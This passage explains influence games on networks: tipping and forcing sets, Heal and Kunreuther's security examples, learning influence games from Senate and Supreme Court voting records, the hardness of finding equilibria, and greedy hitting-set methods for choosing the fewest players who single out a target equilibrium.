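If the game has strategic complements and the target is all +1, every forcing set is also a sufficient control set. Suppose the chosen players are held at +1, the others start at −1, and players who strictly prefer +1 switch to it one at a time. Each switch makes +1 no less attractive to anyone else, so a player who has switched never wants to switch back, and the process ends after at most one switch per free player. At that point no free player strictly prefers to change, so the free players are in equilibrium. Since a forcing set leaves them only one equilibrium, all +1, every free player must have switched.

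This proof relies on strategic complements. With negative influence factors, a player who has switched may want to switch back, and the process may never end.

In a game of strategic complements without ties, sufficient control sets are also forcing sets, so the two coincide. Suppose a sufficient control set left the free players a second equilibrium, with some of them at −1. In the sequence of best responses that leads to all +1, let Ann be the first player to switch to +1 who is at −1 in the second equilibrium. Until she switches, every player at +1 in the sequence is also at +1 in the second equilibrium, so she has at least as much reason to choose +1 in that equilibrium as she had when she switched. Without ties, she strictly preferred +1 when she switched, so she must strictly prefer it in the second equilibrium too. Her −1 is then not a best response, which contradicts the assumption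 that the second equilibrium is an equilibrium.

If there are ties, Ann may have been indifferent when she switched and may be indifferent in the second equilibrium too, so there is no contradiction. A sufficient control set can then fail both of the other tests. Suppose four players in a ring each want to match the majority of their two neighbours. If someone holds one player at +1, the others can switch in turn around the ring, so that player alone is a sufficient control set. But the ring also has equilibria in which two adjacent players are at +1 and the other two are at −1, with every player tied, so seeing one player at +1 does not reveal what the rest are doing. Two players on opposite sides of the ring do single out the equilibrium in which everyone plays +1, and they also form a forcing set.

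The table gives the smallest sizes for the target all +1 in three majority games.

| Network | Singling-out set | Forcing set | Sufficient control set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five players, all linked | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Two triangles joined by a link | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Ring of four | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The smallest singling-out set is never larger than the smallest forcing set, but its size is a poor guide to how many players an intervention would need to control.

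### Tipping coalitions in interdependent security

The economists Geoffrey Heal and Howard Kunreuther had earlier studied sets of this kind in work on terrorism and security. *Interdependent Security* (2004) models airlines that must decide whether to pay for screening bags. An airline that screens its own bags can still lose a plane to an unscreened bag transferred from another airline. Because a bomb can destroy a plane only once, screening is worth less to an airline when other airlines' bags may destroy the plane anyway. Each airline that starts to screen therefore gives the others more reason to screen, which makes this a game of strategic complements.

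Heal and Kunreuther define a critical coalition as a group whose members, if they all invest in security, make investing a best response for everyone outside the group. In one of their examples, three airlines each face a possible loss of 1,000. Screening bags costs 85 each for airlines 1 and 2 and 200 for airline 3. If no one else screens, screening is worth 63 each to airlines 1 and 2 and 162 to airline 3, so none of them does it. If a regulator makes airline 3 screen, screening becomes worth at least 90 to each of the other two, and both follow. The expected cost per trip then falls from 433 to 85 for airlines 1 and 2, and from 352 to 200 for airline 3. Airlines 1 and 2 would gain by paying airline 3 to screen first.

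Vaccination is different because protection by others makes a person's own protection less valuable. Heal and Kunreuther argue that tipping is impossible in such cases because there is only one equilibrium. That reason does not hold for all games of strategic substitutes, since the five-player minority game has 20 equilibria. But in a game of substitutes, one player's decision to act never gives another more reason to act, so a chain of people following one another cannot start.

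Heal and Kunreuther (2006), in *Supermodularity and Tipping*, replaced the one-step test with a condition on equilibria. They restrict the players in a set T to the higher action and call T a tipping set if the only equilibrium of the restricted game has everyone at the higher action. This is the definition of a forcing set with the target all +1. They also distinguish a minimal tipping set, which stops being a tipping set if any member is removed, from a smallest one, which has the fewest members of any tipping set.

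*Social Reinforcement* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2010) illustrates the idea with ten-player games in which a player who acts gets one unit for each other player who acts. If a player who doesn't act gets 0.5, any single player can tip the rest. That player at first gets 0 instead of 0.5, but gains once the others follow. If a player who doesn't act gets 4, a tipping set needs five players. Four players would leave the others exactly indifferent, so they would be a sufficient control set but not a forcing set, just like two players in the committee.

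In a third game, player i receives 0.91 × i for not acting, so players with higher numbers are harder to persuade. If player 10 acts, player 1 follows, because acting now gives it 1 rather than 0.91. Player 2 then follows, because acting gives it 2 rather than 1.82, and so on up to player 9. Player 10 alone is therefore a tipping set. Under the one-step test of 2004, the smallest coalition would have five members, because every outsider must be willing to act before any other outsider does.

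Heal and Kunreuther describe universal action as an equilibrium of this game, but with their numbers it narrowly fails to be one, because player 10 gets 9.1 from not acting and at most 9 from acting. If player 10 were made to act and then released, player 10 would stop, followed by player 9, then player 8, and so on back to player 1. Holding player 10 in place therefore produces universal action only while the hold lasts. This outcome has no singling-out set because it is not an equilibrium of the original game.

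The third game also shows the limits of a rule for finding tipping sets. Heal and Kunreuther assume that a player's action raises every other player's gain from acting by the same amount, whatever the rest are doing. They conclude that the smallest tipping set consists of the players whose actions raise the others' gains the most. This is correct if all players are equally hard to persuade. In the third game, every player has the same effect on the others, but only player 10 can tip the rest alone, because it would be the hardest to persuade and holding it in place removes the need to persuade it.

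### How far the problem differs from choosing seeds

Irfan and Ortiz call their approach and the cascade approach "disparate, non-competing" and list several differences between them. These differences vary in size, and some depend on which cascade model is used.

The clearest difference is in the goal. A marketer who chooses seeds wants as many adopters as possible from a fixed number of seeds, whereas Irfan and Ortiz start with a target equilibrium and look for the fewest players whose choices single it out. The target can be any equilibrium, such as a party-line vote, but the goal function can also count adopters, which brings the two goals closer. Como and colleagues regard maximising the spread from a given budget of players and finding the smallest set that reaches everyone as independent problems, meaning that solving one does not solve the other. That is true for a single budget,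 but with exact solutions for every budget, one could pick the smallest budget that reaches everyone. Approximate solutions are less useful because a guarantee of 63% of the best spread does not show whether full adoption is possible.

A second difference is whether the chosen players are content with the result. The first rioter in Granovetter's example needs no encouragement, but a marketer's seeds are chosen by someone else and may end up preferring not to adopt. Irfan and Ortiz tested this with a game estimated from US Senate voting records from 2007 and 2008. They fixed four senators at yes, started the others at no, and let the others switch in either direction until none of them wanted to. Of all possible groups of four, 1,189 led to at least 60 yes votes, enough to end a filibuster, with a majority of Democrats in favour. In 536 of these cases (45%), at least one of the four would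 rather have voted no.

How much this matters depends on the intervention. A customer who receives a free product may keep using it even if they would not have paid for it, but a senator who regrets a promise may break it. A singling-out set avoids the problem because its target is an equilibrium of the original game. A forcing set for such a target also avoids it, because the held players have no reason to switch once everyone else has moved. In the five-player game, someone who held three players at +1 could release them after the other two had joined, and all five would stay at +1.

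Irfan and Ortiz also contrast their finite networks with the infinite ones they consider typical of work on cascades. Infinite networks appear in the theory of contagion, but not usually in seed selection. Kempe and colleagues ran their experiments on a finite network of physicists, and lecture slides by Chugg (2014), based on a textbook by Easley and Kleinberg, trace a cascade through a network of 17 nodes.

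Irfan and Ortiz also say that cascade models generally do not let players reverse a decision to adopt, which makes the models a poor fit for behaviours such as smoking. However, the non-progressive version by Kempe and colleagues already allowed reversals in 2003. Fazli, Ghodsi and colleagues (2011), in *On the Non-progressive Spread of Influence through Social Networks*, treat models with and without reversals as the two main categories in the field. They consider models without reversals suitable for a monopoly, and models with reversals more suitable for competitive markets. Kempe and colleagues' version still differs from the game because its thresholds can change, while the game's are fixed.

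In games of strategic complements, allowing reversals often makes no difference. If the chosen players stay at +1 and everyone else starts at −1, nobody who switches to +1 ever has a reason to switch back, as the proof above showed. Chugg's slides likewise present the absence of reversals as a property of a coordination game in which neighbours gain by using the same technology. In such games, the players' preferences rule out reversals, so the model does not need a separate rule against them.

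Negative influence is a more substantial difference. Irfan and Ortiz point out that even later cascade models with competing ideas or negative opinions had no negative weights. With negative weights, an additional seed can reduce the spread. The senator who listens to a mentor, a party colleague and a rival votes yes if the mentor is the only seed, but no if the rival is also a seed. If two or more senators are in this position, adding the rival loses more votes than it gains. The expected spread is no longer monotone, so the greedy rule's guarantee no longer holds. This difference disappears in games of strategic complements.

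Irfan and Ortiz do not model how a group reaches an equilibrium, so their condition cannot show whether the group would reach the target. They acknowledge that best responses may not lead to a given equilibrium. They are also unsure what in their approach would correspond to the expected spread, and so whether submodularity has any role in it.

The order of moves does not affect the outcome in the standard cascade models. The same is true in a game of strategic complements if the chosen players are held at +1, the others start at −1 and only players who strictly prefer +1 switch. Play then always ends at the least equilibrium given the held players, which is the one with the fewest adopters. When influence factors have mixed signs, the order can change the outcome, and best responses can cycle forever. Irfan and Ortiz saw no such cycling in their Senate experiments, although the model allows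 it.

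## Building the game from data and finding its equilibria

The tests for influential players all take the influence factors and thresholds as given. An analyst might guess them for a committee of five, but a hundred senators have 9,900 possible links, and nobody records how much one senator's vote influences another's. The votes themselves are public. Honorio and Ortiz (2015), in *Learning the Structure and Parameters of Large-Population Graphical Games from Behavioral Data*, estimate a linear influence game from such a voting record alone, without data on payoffs, the network, or the order in which people decided.

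### Learning a game from votes

The method assumes that most recorded votes are equilibria of an unknown game. With probability q, the group settles on one of the game's equilibria, each equally likely. With probability 1 − q, noise produces one of the other joint actions, also equally likely. The method then picks the game that makes the recorded votes most probable.

A game can make every recorded vote an equilibrium and still be a poor estimate. If all influence factors and thresholds are zero, every player is always tied and every joint action is an equilibrium, so the game fits any record equally well. Suppose a committee of five has taken ten votes, eight of them unanimous and two split. The five-player majority game has only two equilibria, the two unanimous outcomes, so with q = 0.8 it gives each unanimous vote a probability of 0.4 and each split vote a probability of 0.2/30. The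 game in which everyone is always tied gives each vote a probability of 1/32. The full record is about 33 million times as probable under the majority game, even though that game treats the two split votes as noise.

In general, let p be the share of recorded votes that are equilibria of a game, and let E be the number of equilibria among its 2^n joint actions. With q set to its best value, which is p, the average log-probability of a recorded vote is

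p log(p/E) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(2^n − E))

As long as equilibria are more common in the record than expected by chance, this value rises with p and falls with E. A good game therefore has many of the observed votes among its equilibria and few other equilibria.

Counting equilibria is hard, so Honorio and Ortiz look for a way to leave E out. They prove that a linear influence game has few equilibria with high probability, and conclude that it is reasonable to concentrate on making as many recorded votes as possible into equilibria. A vote is an equilibrium if x_i f_i is zero or positive for every player i, which means that each player's vote agrees with the sign of the influence on that player. The task then resembles predicting each senator's vote from the votes of the other 99, and logistic regression, a standard statistical method, can do that for one player at a time. For player i,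 it chooses the influence factors and the threshold that minimise

average over votes of log(1 + exp(−x_i f_i)) + λ × (|b_i| + sum over j of |w_ji|)

The first part is small when the recorded action gave player i a clearly positive payoff, and large when the player would have done better to vote the other way. A tie makes this part equal to log 2, or about 0.69, which discourages the useless game in which everyone is always tied. The second part is a penalty that sets many influence factors to exactly zero, leaving a network with few links. The analyst chooses λ, and a larger value gives fewer links.

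### What a perfect record would reveal

Ghoshal and Honorio (2016), in *From Behavior to Sparse Graphical Games*, proved that if the votes come from a linear influence game with n players, each influenced by at most k others, the player-by-player regression recovers exactly the right set of equilibria with high probability. The number of votes it needs grows in proportion to log n and polynomially in k. *Learning Graphical Games from Behavioral Data* (Ghoshal and Honorio, 2017) tightened the result to about k² log n votes and showed that no method can succeed with fewer than about k log n. The newer proof also allows other kinds of noise, such as each player independently departing from the equilibrium action occasionally. Going from 100 players to 10,000 only doubles the number of votes required, because it grows with log n. However, these formulas leave out constants, so an analyst can't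 use them to determine whether a particular record is long enough.

The guarantee requires every equilibrium to be strict. If a player is indifferent between actions in some equilibrium, even a tiny error in the estimated weights can make the player prefer the other action, which removes that equilibrium from the learned game. The five-player majority game meets this condition, but the minority version does not, because each of its 20 equilibria has at least one indifferent player.

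Even under these conditions, the method recovers the equilibria but not the game itself, because different games can have the same equilibria. This is harmless when the games differ only in scale, since doubling a player's influence factors and threshold doesn't change that player's best responses. It matters more when the games differ in who influences whom. If two senators always vote alike, each may want to match the other, or one may follow a colleague who is indifferent. Both games have the same two equilibria, so under the basic noise model, who influences whom can't be determined from any number of votes.

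This affects the tests for influential players in different ways. Suppose five players form a star, in which player 1 is linked to each of the other four, those four have no links among themselves, and everyone wants to match the majority of their neighbours. The outer players must match player 1, so the only equilibria are all +1 and all −1, as in the five-player majority game. Singling-out sets depend only on the list of equilibria, so they are the same in both games, and any single player is one. But holding player 1 at +1 brings everyone to +1 in the star, while the fully linked majority game requires holding three players at +1. A lobbyist with a perfect record of equilibrium votes therefore could not tell whether capturing one vote is enough or three are needed.

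Data on how people respond when the group is out of equilibrium could help distinguish such games. *Learning Binary Multi-Scale Games on Networks* drops the assumption that observed behaviour is an equilibrium. It uses a model in which players choose actions with higher payoffs more often but not always, and fits it to a time series of actions, which a record of final votes does not contain.

### The Supreme Court and the Senate

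Irfan and Ortiz used this approach to learn a game for the nine justices who sat together on the US Supreme Court from 1994 to 2004, with a version of the regression that fits all the justices simultaneously and sets no links to zero. Their data consist of 971 votes. They recorded a yes when a justice was on the winning side or absent, and a no when the justice dissented. A yes therefore doesn't depend on what the case was about, and "everyone votes yes" means that the Court was unanimous.

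The learned game has 589 of the 971 votes, or 61%, among its equilibria. Most of these follow one of two patterns.

| Pattern | Votes | Votes that are equilibria of the learned game |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 438 | 438 |
| Scalia, Thomas, Rehnquist, O'Connor and Kennedy against the other four | 85 | 85 |
| All other patterns | 448 | 66 |
| Total | 971 | 589 |

Outside the two most common patterns, the game accounts for only about 15% of the votes. Even a game with no influence would do fairly well on this measure. If every justice had a negative threshold and ignored the others, the only equilibrium would be a unanimous yes, which covers 438 votes, and the influence factors add 151.

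It is also unclear whether those 151 votes reflect influence. The learned game uses the same thresholds for every case, so only the influence factors can account for some cases being easy and others dividing the justices by ideology. If several justices change sides together because the question before them has changed, the regression attributes this to the influence factors between them. The strongest factor, about 0.43, runs from Justice Scalia to Justice Thomas, and according to Irfan and Ortiz, negative factors occur only between the conservatives, the liberals and Justice Kennedy, whom they class as a moderate. Two justices who read the law the same way would produce the same numbers even if they never tried to persuade each other.

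The Senate games have the same weakness. The regression produces 936 links in the game for the 101st Congress, an average of about nine influencers per senator, and 762 in the game for the 110th, which sat from January 2007 to January 2009, an average of about eight. Honorio and Ortiz point to features of the 110th that match what observers of Congress already believed. Senators are more likely to be influenced by members of their own party, and the Republicans are more tightly linked than the Democrats. Joe Biden, Hillary Clinton, John McCain and Barack Obama have very few outgoing links, and Obama directly influences only one colleague, Russ Feingold. Honorio and Ortiz suggest that all four were busy running for president and exercised their influence through other senior members. But candidates also miss votes while campaigning, which leaves less evidence for estimating their influence.

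Honorio and Ortiz acknowledge that models learned from real-world data are "impossible to validate" and offer this agreement with common opinion as anecdotal support. Testing a game on votes left out of the estimation would show whether it predicts who votes with whom, but it could do so equally well if senators merely shared views and didn't influence each other. A better test would use an outside change to a single player. Irfan and Ortiz mention one, the election of the Republican Scott Brown to the Massachusetts seat of the late Democrat Ted Kennedy. They propose using the game to predict its effects under various assumptions about Brown, but leave this to future work. Until someone compares such predictions with actual votes, the learned games are best read as summaries of voting patterns, and the claim that one senator's vote would change another's remains an assumption.

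### Why equilibria are hard to find

The next task is to find the game's equilibria. With a hundred senators, there are 2^100 joint actions, too many to check one by one. Irfan and Ortiz prove that deciding whether a linear influence game has any equilibrium is NP-complete. A proposed equilibrium is easy to check, but finding one is as hard as solving any other problem whose answers are easy to check. Unless P = NP, no method can do this quickly for every game.

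The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard puzzle, into a game. The puzzle is to decide whether a list of clauses, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", can all hold at once. The game has one player for each true-or-false variable and one for each clause. A variable player chooses +1 for true and −1 for false. A clause player's best response is +1 if at least one of the clause's three conditions holds and −1 otherwise. A variable player is indifferent between its two choices when the players for all the clauses containing its variable choose +1, but each of those players that chooses −1 gives it a reason to take the value that would satisfy that clause.

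Now suppose a clause player were at −1 in some equilibrium. None of that clause's conditions would hold, so its three variables would all have the wrong values. Every other clause at −1 that mentions one of these variables would also need that variable to take the opposite value, and clauses at +1 exert no net pressure. Each of the three variable players would therefore strictly prefer to switch, which contradicts equilibrium. So in every equilibrium all clause players are at +1, and the variable players' actions solve the puzzle. Conversely, every solution gives an equilibrium. A fast test for whether an equilibrium exists would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which is possible only if P = NP.

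Deciding whether some equilibrium has at least a given number of adopters is NP-complete, so even identifying the desired outcome can be hard when the goal is as many adopters as possible. Deciding whether only one equilibrium has a given set of players all at +1 is co-NP-complete. For a target in which those players choose +1, this is exactly the singling-out test. A second matching equilibrium gives a quick proof that the set fails, but there may be no short proof that it succeeds. Simulation gives a good estimate of what a set of seeds achieves in a cascade model, but an estimate is of little use for the singling-out test, because the answer depends on whether there is one matching equilibrium or two.

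Counting equilibria is harder still. It is #P-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for counting problems, even in a star, where one central player is linked to all the others and there are no other links. Irfan and Ortiz show this by turning the knapsack problem into a game. Suppose a bag can hold a total weight of 5, and there are three items with weights 2, 3 and 4. Each item becomes an outer player, who acts if the item goes into the bag. The influence factors are set so that the central player acts in every equilibrium, which leaves each outer player indifferent between acting and not acting. Acting is a best response for the central player only if the weights of the outer players who act add up to at most 5. The equilibria therefore match the five ways of packing the bag: nothing, any single item, or the items with weights 2 and 3. No one knows a fast way to count such packings exactly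 when there are many items with large weights. Irfan and Ortiz leave open whether a fast approximate count is possible.

### Games in which the task is easier

If no influence factor is negative, finding an equilibrium is easy. Best responses that start from all −1 reach the least equilibrium, the one with the fewest adopters, in at most n rounds because nobody switches back. Starting from all +1 and switching downwards gives the equilibrium with the most adopters. Any other equilibria lie between these two, so if the two are the same, the game has only one. Listing every equilibrium can still take very long. For example, thirty separate triangles of players who each want to match their neighbours have 2^30 equilibria, more than a billion, because each triangle can settle on either action.

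Trees, which are networks without loops, also allow a fast method, even with negative influence factors. Irfan and Ortiz's algorithm starts at the outermost players and moves inwards. For each player, it records which of the player's actions are compatible with each action of the next player along, given that everyone further out must also be playing a best response. Because influences add up, if a neighbour further out could take either action, the algorithm only has to consider the one that most favours the action it is checking. A player with d neighbours therefore takes a number of steps proportional to d, instead of the 2^d needed to check every combination of the neighbours' actions. The whole tree takes a number of steps proportional to n times the largest number of neighbours any player has. The algorithm either finds an equilibrium or shows that there is none. A star is a tree, so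 finding one equilibrium in it is quick even though counting them all is not.

When influence is symmetric, so that w_ij = w_ji for every pair, an equilibrium always exists. The proof uses a single number for each joint action, called a potential:

Φ(x) = sum over all i of x_i × (½ × sum over all j ≠ i of w_ji x_j − b_i)

If a player gains by switching, Φ rises by exactly that gain. There are finitely many joint actions, so Φ must eventually stop rising, and when no player can raise it by switching, the players are in equilibrium. In the five-player majority game, Φ is the number of pairs who agree minus the number who disagree. It is −2 when the group is split three to two, 2 when split four to one, and 10 when unanimous.

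This argument does not limit the number of switches needed to reach an equilibrium. Even with all thresholds at zero, finding an equilibrium of a symmetric game is PLS-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem of finding a point that no single small change can improve. No fast method is known for PLS-complete problems. The difficulty depends on influence factors having very different sizes. If all of them are 1 or −1 and all thresholds are zero, each strict improvement raises Φ by at least 2, and Φ cannot exceed the number of pairs of players, so best responses reach an equilibrium quickly.

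Irfan and Ortiz also prove that an equilibrium exists when each player influences all the others equally and all influences have the same sign. The strength of influence can differ from player to player, so the game need not be symmetric. The learned Senate games belong to none of these classes, so Irfan and Ortiz had to search for their equilibria.

### Searching for every equilibrium

Their search fixes players' actions one at a time and backtracks whenever the actions fixed so far cannot be part of any equilibrium. How quickly it detects this depends on the order of the players. The search starts with the player who has the most outgoing links. After that, it always picks the player with the strongest influence on someone whose action is already fixed, because that player is the most likely to expose a contradiction.

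After each choice, the search tests every player whose action is fixed. To find the highest and lowest totals that could still occur, it adds up the influence from the other fixed players, then adds or subtracts the absolute values of the undecided players' influence factors. If a player is at +1 and the highest possible total is below the player's threshold, no equilibrium can contain the current choices. The same is true if a player is at −1 and the lowest possible total is above the threshold. In the five-player majority game, suppose the search has set players 1, 2 and 3 to +1 and player 4 to −1. Player 4's total is 3 from the first three players, plus or minus 1 from player 5, so it is at least 2 and player 4 cannot stay at −1. The search drops this branch without choosing an action for player 5.

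The search also checks which actions are still possible for players it has not yet assigned. Once players 1, 2 and 3 are at +1, players 4 and 5 have only one possible action left, and in a larger network this would limit their neighbours' choices too. The NashProp algorithm works out these consequences by repeatedly passing tables of still-possible actions between neighbours. In general, the computation this takes grows exponentially with the number of neighbours, but Irfan and Ortiz avoid this with the same shortcut as in trees. In their experiments, NashProp made the search considerably faster.

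Dividing the network improves the method further. A separator is a group of players whose removal leaves the rest in parts with no links between them. The method solves each part together with the separator, treating the separator's members as indifferent between their two actions so that no equilibrium is lost. It then joins solutions that agree on the separator's actions and checks each result against the original game to remove any false equilibria.

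For example, in the network of two triangles joined by a link between players 3 and 4, player 3 alone is a separator, dividing players 1 and 2 from players 4, 5 and 6. If player 3 is treated as indifferent, each side has four solutions, two for each action of player 3. Joining the solutions that agree on player 3's action gives eight candidates to check instead of 64 joint actions. Four of them fail because player 3 would choose a different action from both players 1 and 2. The other four are the equilibria.

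The method found 143,601 equilibria for the Senate of the 101st Congress and 310,608 for the 110th. On a desktop computer, solving the 110th took about seven hours with a separator and about 15 hours without one. An analyst can speed up the search by ignoring some links when choosing the separator, which makes the separator smaller. The search may then miss some equilibria, but every one it finds is still an equilibrium of the full game.

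These counts are tiny compared with the roughly 10^30 possible votes, but large compared with the data. The Senate takes only several hundred recorded votes in a two-year Congress, so nearly all of the 310,608 equilibria are outcomes that never occurred. They still affect the choice of influential senators, because a singling-out set has to rule out every equilibrium other than the target. The size and membership of the set therefore depend mostly on which unobserved votes are equilibria of the learned game.

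Artificial games have far fewer equilibria. Irfan and Ortiz generated networks of 25 players, with each possible link present with probability 1/2. When every influence factor was −1, the games had about 195 equilibria on average. When positive and negative factors were equally likely, about 5% of the games had no equilibrium.

### When no equilibrium exists

Games without equilibria become much more common in large networks that contain both people who want to fit in and people who want to stand out. Cao and colleagues study two-action games in which each player weights all neighbours equally but players may otherwise differ. They prove that any such game is equivalent to one with only three types: conformists, who want to match the majority of their neighbours; rebels, who want to be in the minority; and stubborn players, who never change. The conversion preserves equilibria and the paths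 of best responses, and it adds stubborn neighbours to represent different thresholds. For example, a player with four neighbours who acts only if at least three of them do becomes a conformist with a fifth neighbour who never acts.

An equilibrium exists if no conformist is linked to a rebel. One also exists if, for one of the two actions, at least half of each conformist's neighbours are either conformists or stubborn players who take that action. If all the conformists choose that action, none will want to change, whatever the rebels do. The remaining game among the rebels is a potential game, so it has an equilibrium too.

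One small group of players can be enough to rule out an equilibrium. Suppose a conformist's only neighbour is a rebel, and the rebel's only other neighbours are two stubborn players, one fixed at each action. The stubborn players' influences on the rebel cancel out, so the conformist wants to match the rebel and the rebel wants to differ from the conformist. One of them therefore always wants to switch, whatever happens elsewhere in the network. Cao and colleagues prove that if types are assigned at random in a network with few links per player, the probability of an equilibrium approaches zero as the network grows, because such a group almost certainly occurs somewhere. *Equilibria in heterogeneous multi-strategy network games* (Pei, Cao and Zhang, 2026) extends this result to more than two actions and a wider range of random networks.

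When everyone is linked to everyone else, however, and there are two actions and at least one conformist, Pei and colleagues show that the game lacks an equilibrium only if the number of players is even and the number of rebels is at least the number of conformists plus the difference between the numbers of stubborn players on the two sides. For example, a committee of one conformist and four rebels has an equilibrium in which the conformist and two rebels choose one action and the remaining two choose the other. With a fifth rebel, there is no equilibrium, because the conformist would need at least three of the five rebels on the same side, and those rebels would then be in the majority and want to switch.

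The learned Senate games avoid this problem partly because party allies are linked mainly to each other. The regression also helps because it is designed to fit influence factors that make recorded votes equilibria, and a game that reproduces even a single vote has at least one equilibrium.

In a game without equilibria, best responses never settle, and a singling-out set has no equilibrium to identify. Fixing some players' actions can still force an outcome. If one conformist and one rebel are linked only to each other, neither will settle, but if someone holds the rebel at +1, the conformist's only best response is +1. The rebel alone is then a forcing set for the outcome in which both play +1, even though that outcome is not an equilibrium.

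## Finding the smallest set that singles out a desired equilibrium

If an analyst has listed a game's equilibria, they can find a set of players that singles out the target by comparing joint actions, without going back to the influence factors or thresholds. A set singles out the target if, in every other equilibrium on the list, at least one of its players acts differently than in the target. In 2011, Irfan and Ortiz proved that finding the smallest such set is equivalent to minimum hitting set, a standard problem in computer science. The greedy rule therefore has a guarantee here too, though not the same one it has for choosing seeds in a cascade.

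### From equilibria to hitting sets

Irfan and Ortiz illustrate the idea with a game of nine players and three equilibria, here called X, Y and Z.

| Equilibrium | Players at +1 | Players at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 4, 7 | 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9 |
| Y | 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Z | 6, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 |

Suppose the target is X. Player 1 is at +1 in X and −1 in both Y and Z, so player 1 alone singles out X. Player 4 at +1, player 8 at −1, or player 9 at −1 would also be enough.

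If the target is Y, the smallest set has two players. Only players 1, 4, 8 and 9 act differently in X than in Y, and only players 6 and 7 act differently in Z than in Y. No player is in both groups, so the set must include one from each.

| Target | Players who rule out the other equilibria | Smallest singling-out sets |
|---|---|---|
| X | Y: 1, 4, 8, 9; Z: 1, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1, 4, 8 or 9 alone |
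| Y | X: 1, 4, 8, 9; Z: 6, 7 | one of 1, 4, 8, 9 together with 6 or 7 |
| Z | X: 1, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9; Y: 6, 7 | 6 or 7 alone |

A player's influence in this sense depends on the target equilibrium. Player 1 alone is enough to single out X, but is no help in singling out Z, because the set must include player 6 or 7, and either one is enough without player 1. Players 2, 3 and 5 never help, since they choose −1 in all three equilibria.

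In general, let x* be the target and y any other equilibrium. The disagreement set D(y) contains every player i whose action y_i differs from x*_i. A set S singles out x* exactly when

S contains at least one member of D(y), for every equilibrium y other than x*

A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set in the collection, and the minimum hitting set problem is to find the smallest hitting set.

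The conversion also works in reverse. Given any collection of sets of players, let the target be everyone at +1. For each set in the collection, add a joint action in which its members play −1 and everyone else plays +1. The players who rule out that joint action are exactly the members of the set. A method that quickly found the smallest singling-out set for every list of joint actions would therefore solve every hitting set problem quickly.

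If several equilibria are equally desirable, the analyst can solve the problem for each and keep the smallest set. In the nine-player game, if either Y or Z would do, Z is the better target because it requires one player instead of two.

### The greedy algorithm

The greedy algorithm starts with no players chosen and a list of all the equilibria. At each step, it adds the player whose action in the desired equilibrium rules out the most others still on the list, and removes those from the list. It stops when only the desired equilibrium is left. It always reaches that point, because every other equilibrium differs from the desired one in at least one player's action.

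To see how many players this can take, let E be the number of equilibria and m the size of the smallest singling-out set. As in the proof of the 1 − 1/e guarantee, each greedy pick closes at least 1/m of the gap, which here is the number of undesired equilibria still on the list. After t picks, that number is therefore at most

(E − 1) × (1 − 1/m)^t

Once t reaches m × ln(E − 1), where ln is the natural logarithm, this number is below 1, so no undesired equilibrium remains. Allowing for rounding t up to a whole number, the greedy set has at most m × (1 + ln E) players.

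The factor 1 + ln E grows slowly, from about 4 for 20 equilibria to 8 for a thousand and 15 for a million. If some players are harder to approach than others, the analyst can give each player a weight for difficulty and always pick the one who rules out the most equilibria per unit of weight. The total weight is then at most the same factor times the smallest possible total.

No efficient method can do much better for lists in general. Irfan and Ortiz point out that a 1997 result by Raz and Safra implies that, if P ≠ NP, no efficient method always comes within a factor of c × ln E of the smallest set, where c is some positive constant. In 1998, Feige brought the constant close to 1 under a somewhat stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

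These limits concern arbitrary lists of joint actions, but not every list can be the set of equilibria of a linear influence game. For example, no three-player game of this kind has as its only equilibria the four joint actions in which either nobody or exactly two players choose +1. Because influences add up, each player could fit this pattern only by being indifferent between the two actions whatever the others did, and then all eight joint actions would be equilibria. So the hardness result does not by itself rule out a better method for linear influence games.

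### Counting instead of listing

The algorithm uses only counts of equilibria, not the equilibria themselves. For each candidate, it counts the equilibria in which that candidate and the players chosen so far all take their prescribed actions. It picks the candidate with the lowest count and stops when the count reaches 1. Choosing six senators out of a hundred this way takes at most 585 counts.

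But each count can be very hard to obtain. Counting equilibria is #P-complete even in a star, because the central player has many neighbours. Counting is quick in trees where no player has more than a few neighbours, because the table of each player's best responses is then small. For the Senate, Irfan and Ortiz listed all the equilibria and counted from the list.

If the list of equilibria is incomplete, the chosen set may fail in the full game, because the chosen players may all act the same way in a missing equilibrium as in the desired one. The size of the smallest set for an incomplete list is still a lower limit on the size needed in the full game, because any set that rules out all the undesired equilibria also rules out those on the list.

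### Diminishing returns in the equilibria ruled out

As a possible counterpart to the expected spread, Irfan and Ortiz suggest the function

h(S) − λ × (number of equilibria in which the players in S take their prescribed actions)

where h(S) is the preference among sets and λ is a positive constant. They could not say whether it is submodular, even for the most common choices of goal and preference, and thought that an answer would require a mathematical description of the game's equilibria.

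For a fixed target, no such description is necessary. Let R(S) be the number of undesired equilibria that the players in S rule out. Each player rules out a fixed collection of equilibria, those in which that player departs from the prescribed action, and a set of players rules out every equilibrium in at least one member's collection. This is the noticeboard problem again, with players as the boards and undesired equilibria as the residents. R is therefore a coverage function, which makes it monotone, submodular, and zero for the empty set. This holds whatever the signs of the influence factors, because the game only affects which equilibria are on the list.

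The greedy algorithm's original guarantee is that its first k picks rule out at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) as many undesired equilibria as the best set of k players would. An analyst who can observe only three senators can therefore use the algorithm to narrow down the outcome, even if singling it out would take six.

The function Irfan and Ortiz suggest equals h(S) + λR(S) minus a constant. If h(S) is the negative of the number of players in S, or a sum of individual player weights, this function is also submodular. It is not monotone, because adding a player who rules out nothing can lower it. The 63% guarantee therefore applies to R but not to the combined function.

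The guarantee applies to the number of equilibria eliminated, which can be a poor guide to the number of adopters gained. Suppose a town has one club with 90 members and three clubs with three members each. The clubs have no links between them, and everyone wants to match the majority of the other members of their own club. All the members of a club choose the same action in equilibrium, so there are 2^4 = 16 equilibria. If the target is everyone at +1, selecting any player rules out the eight equilibria in which that player's club is at −1. The greedy algorithm therefore ranks members of the large club and members of the small ones equally. But in the eight equilibria that remain, the average number of players at +1 is 94.5 if the selected player is from the large club and 51 if the player is from a small one.

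### When the greedy algorithm picks too many players

Suppose there are six undesired equilibria, numbered 1 to 6. Player A rules out 1, 2 and 3, player B rules out 4, 5 and 6, and player C rules out 2, 3, 5 and 6. The other players rule out too few to matter. The greedy algorithm starts with C, who rules out four. Equilibria 1 and 4 are left, and no player rules out both, so it has to add A and B. It ends up with three players, although A and B would have been enough.

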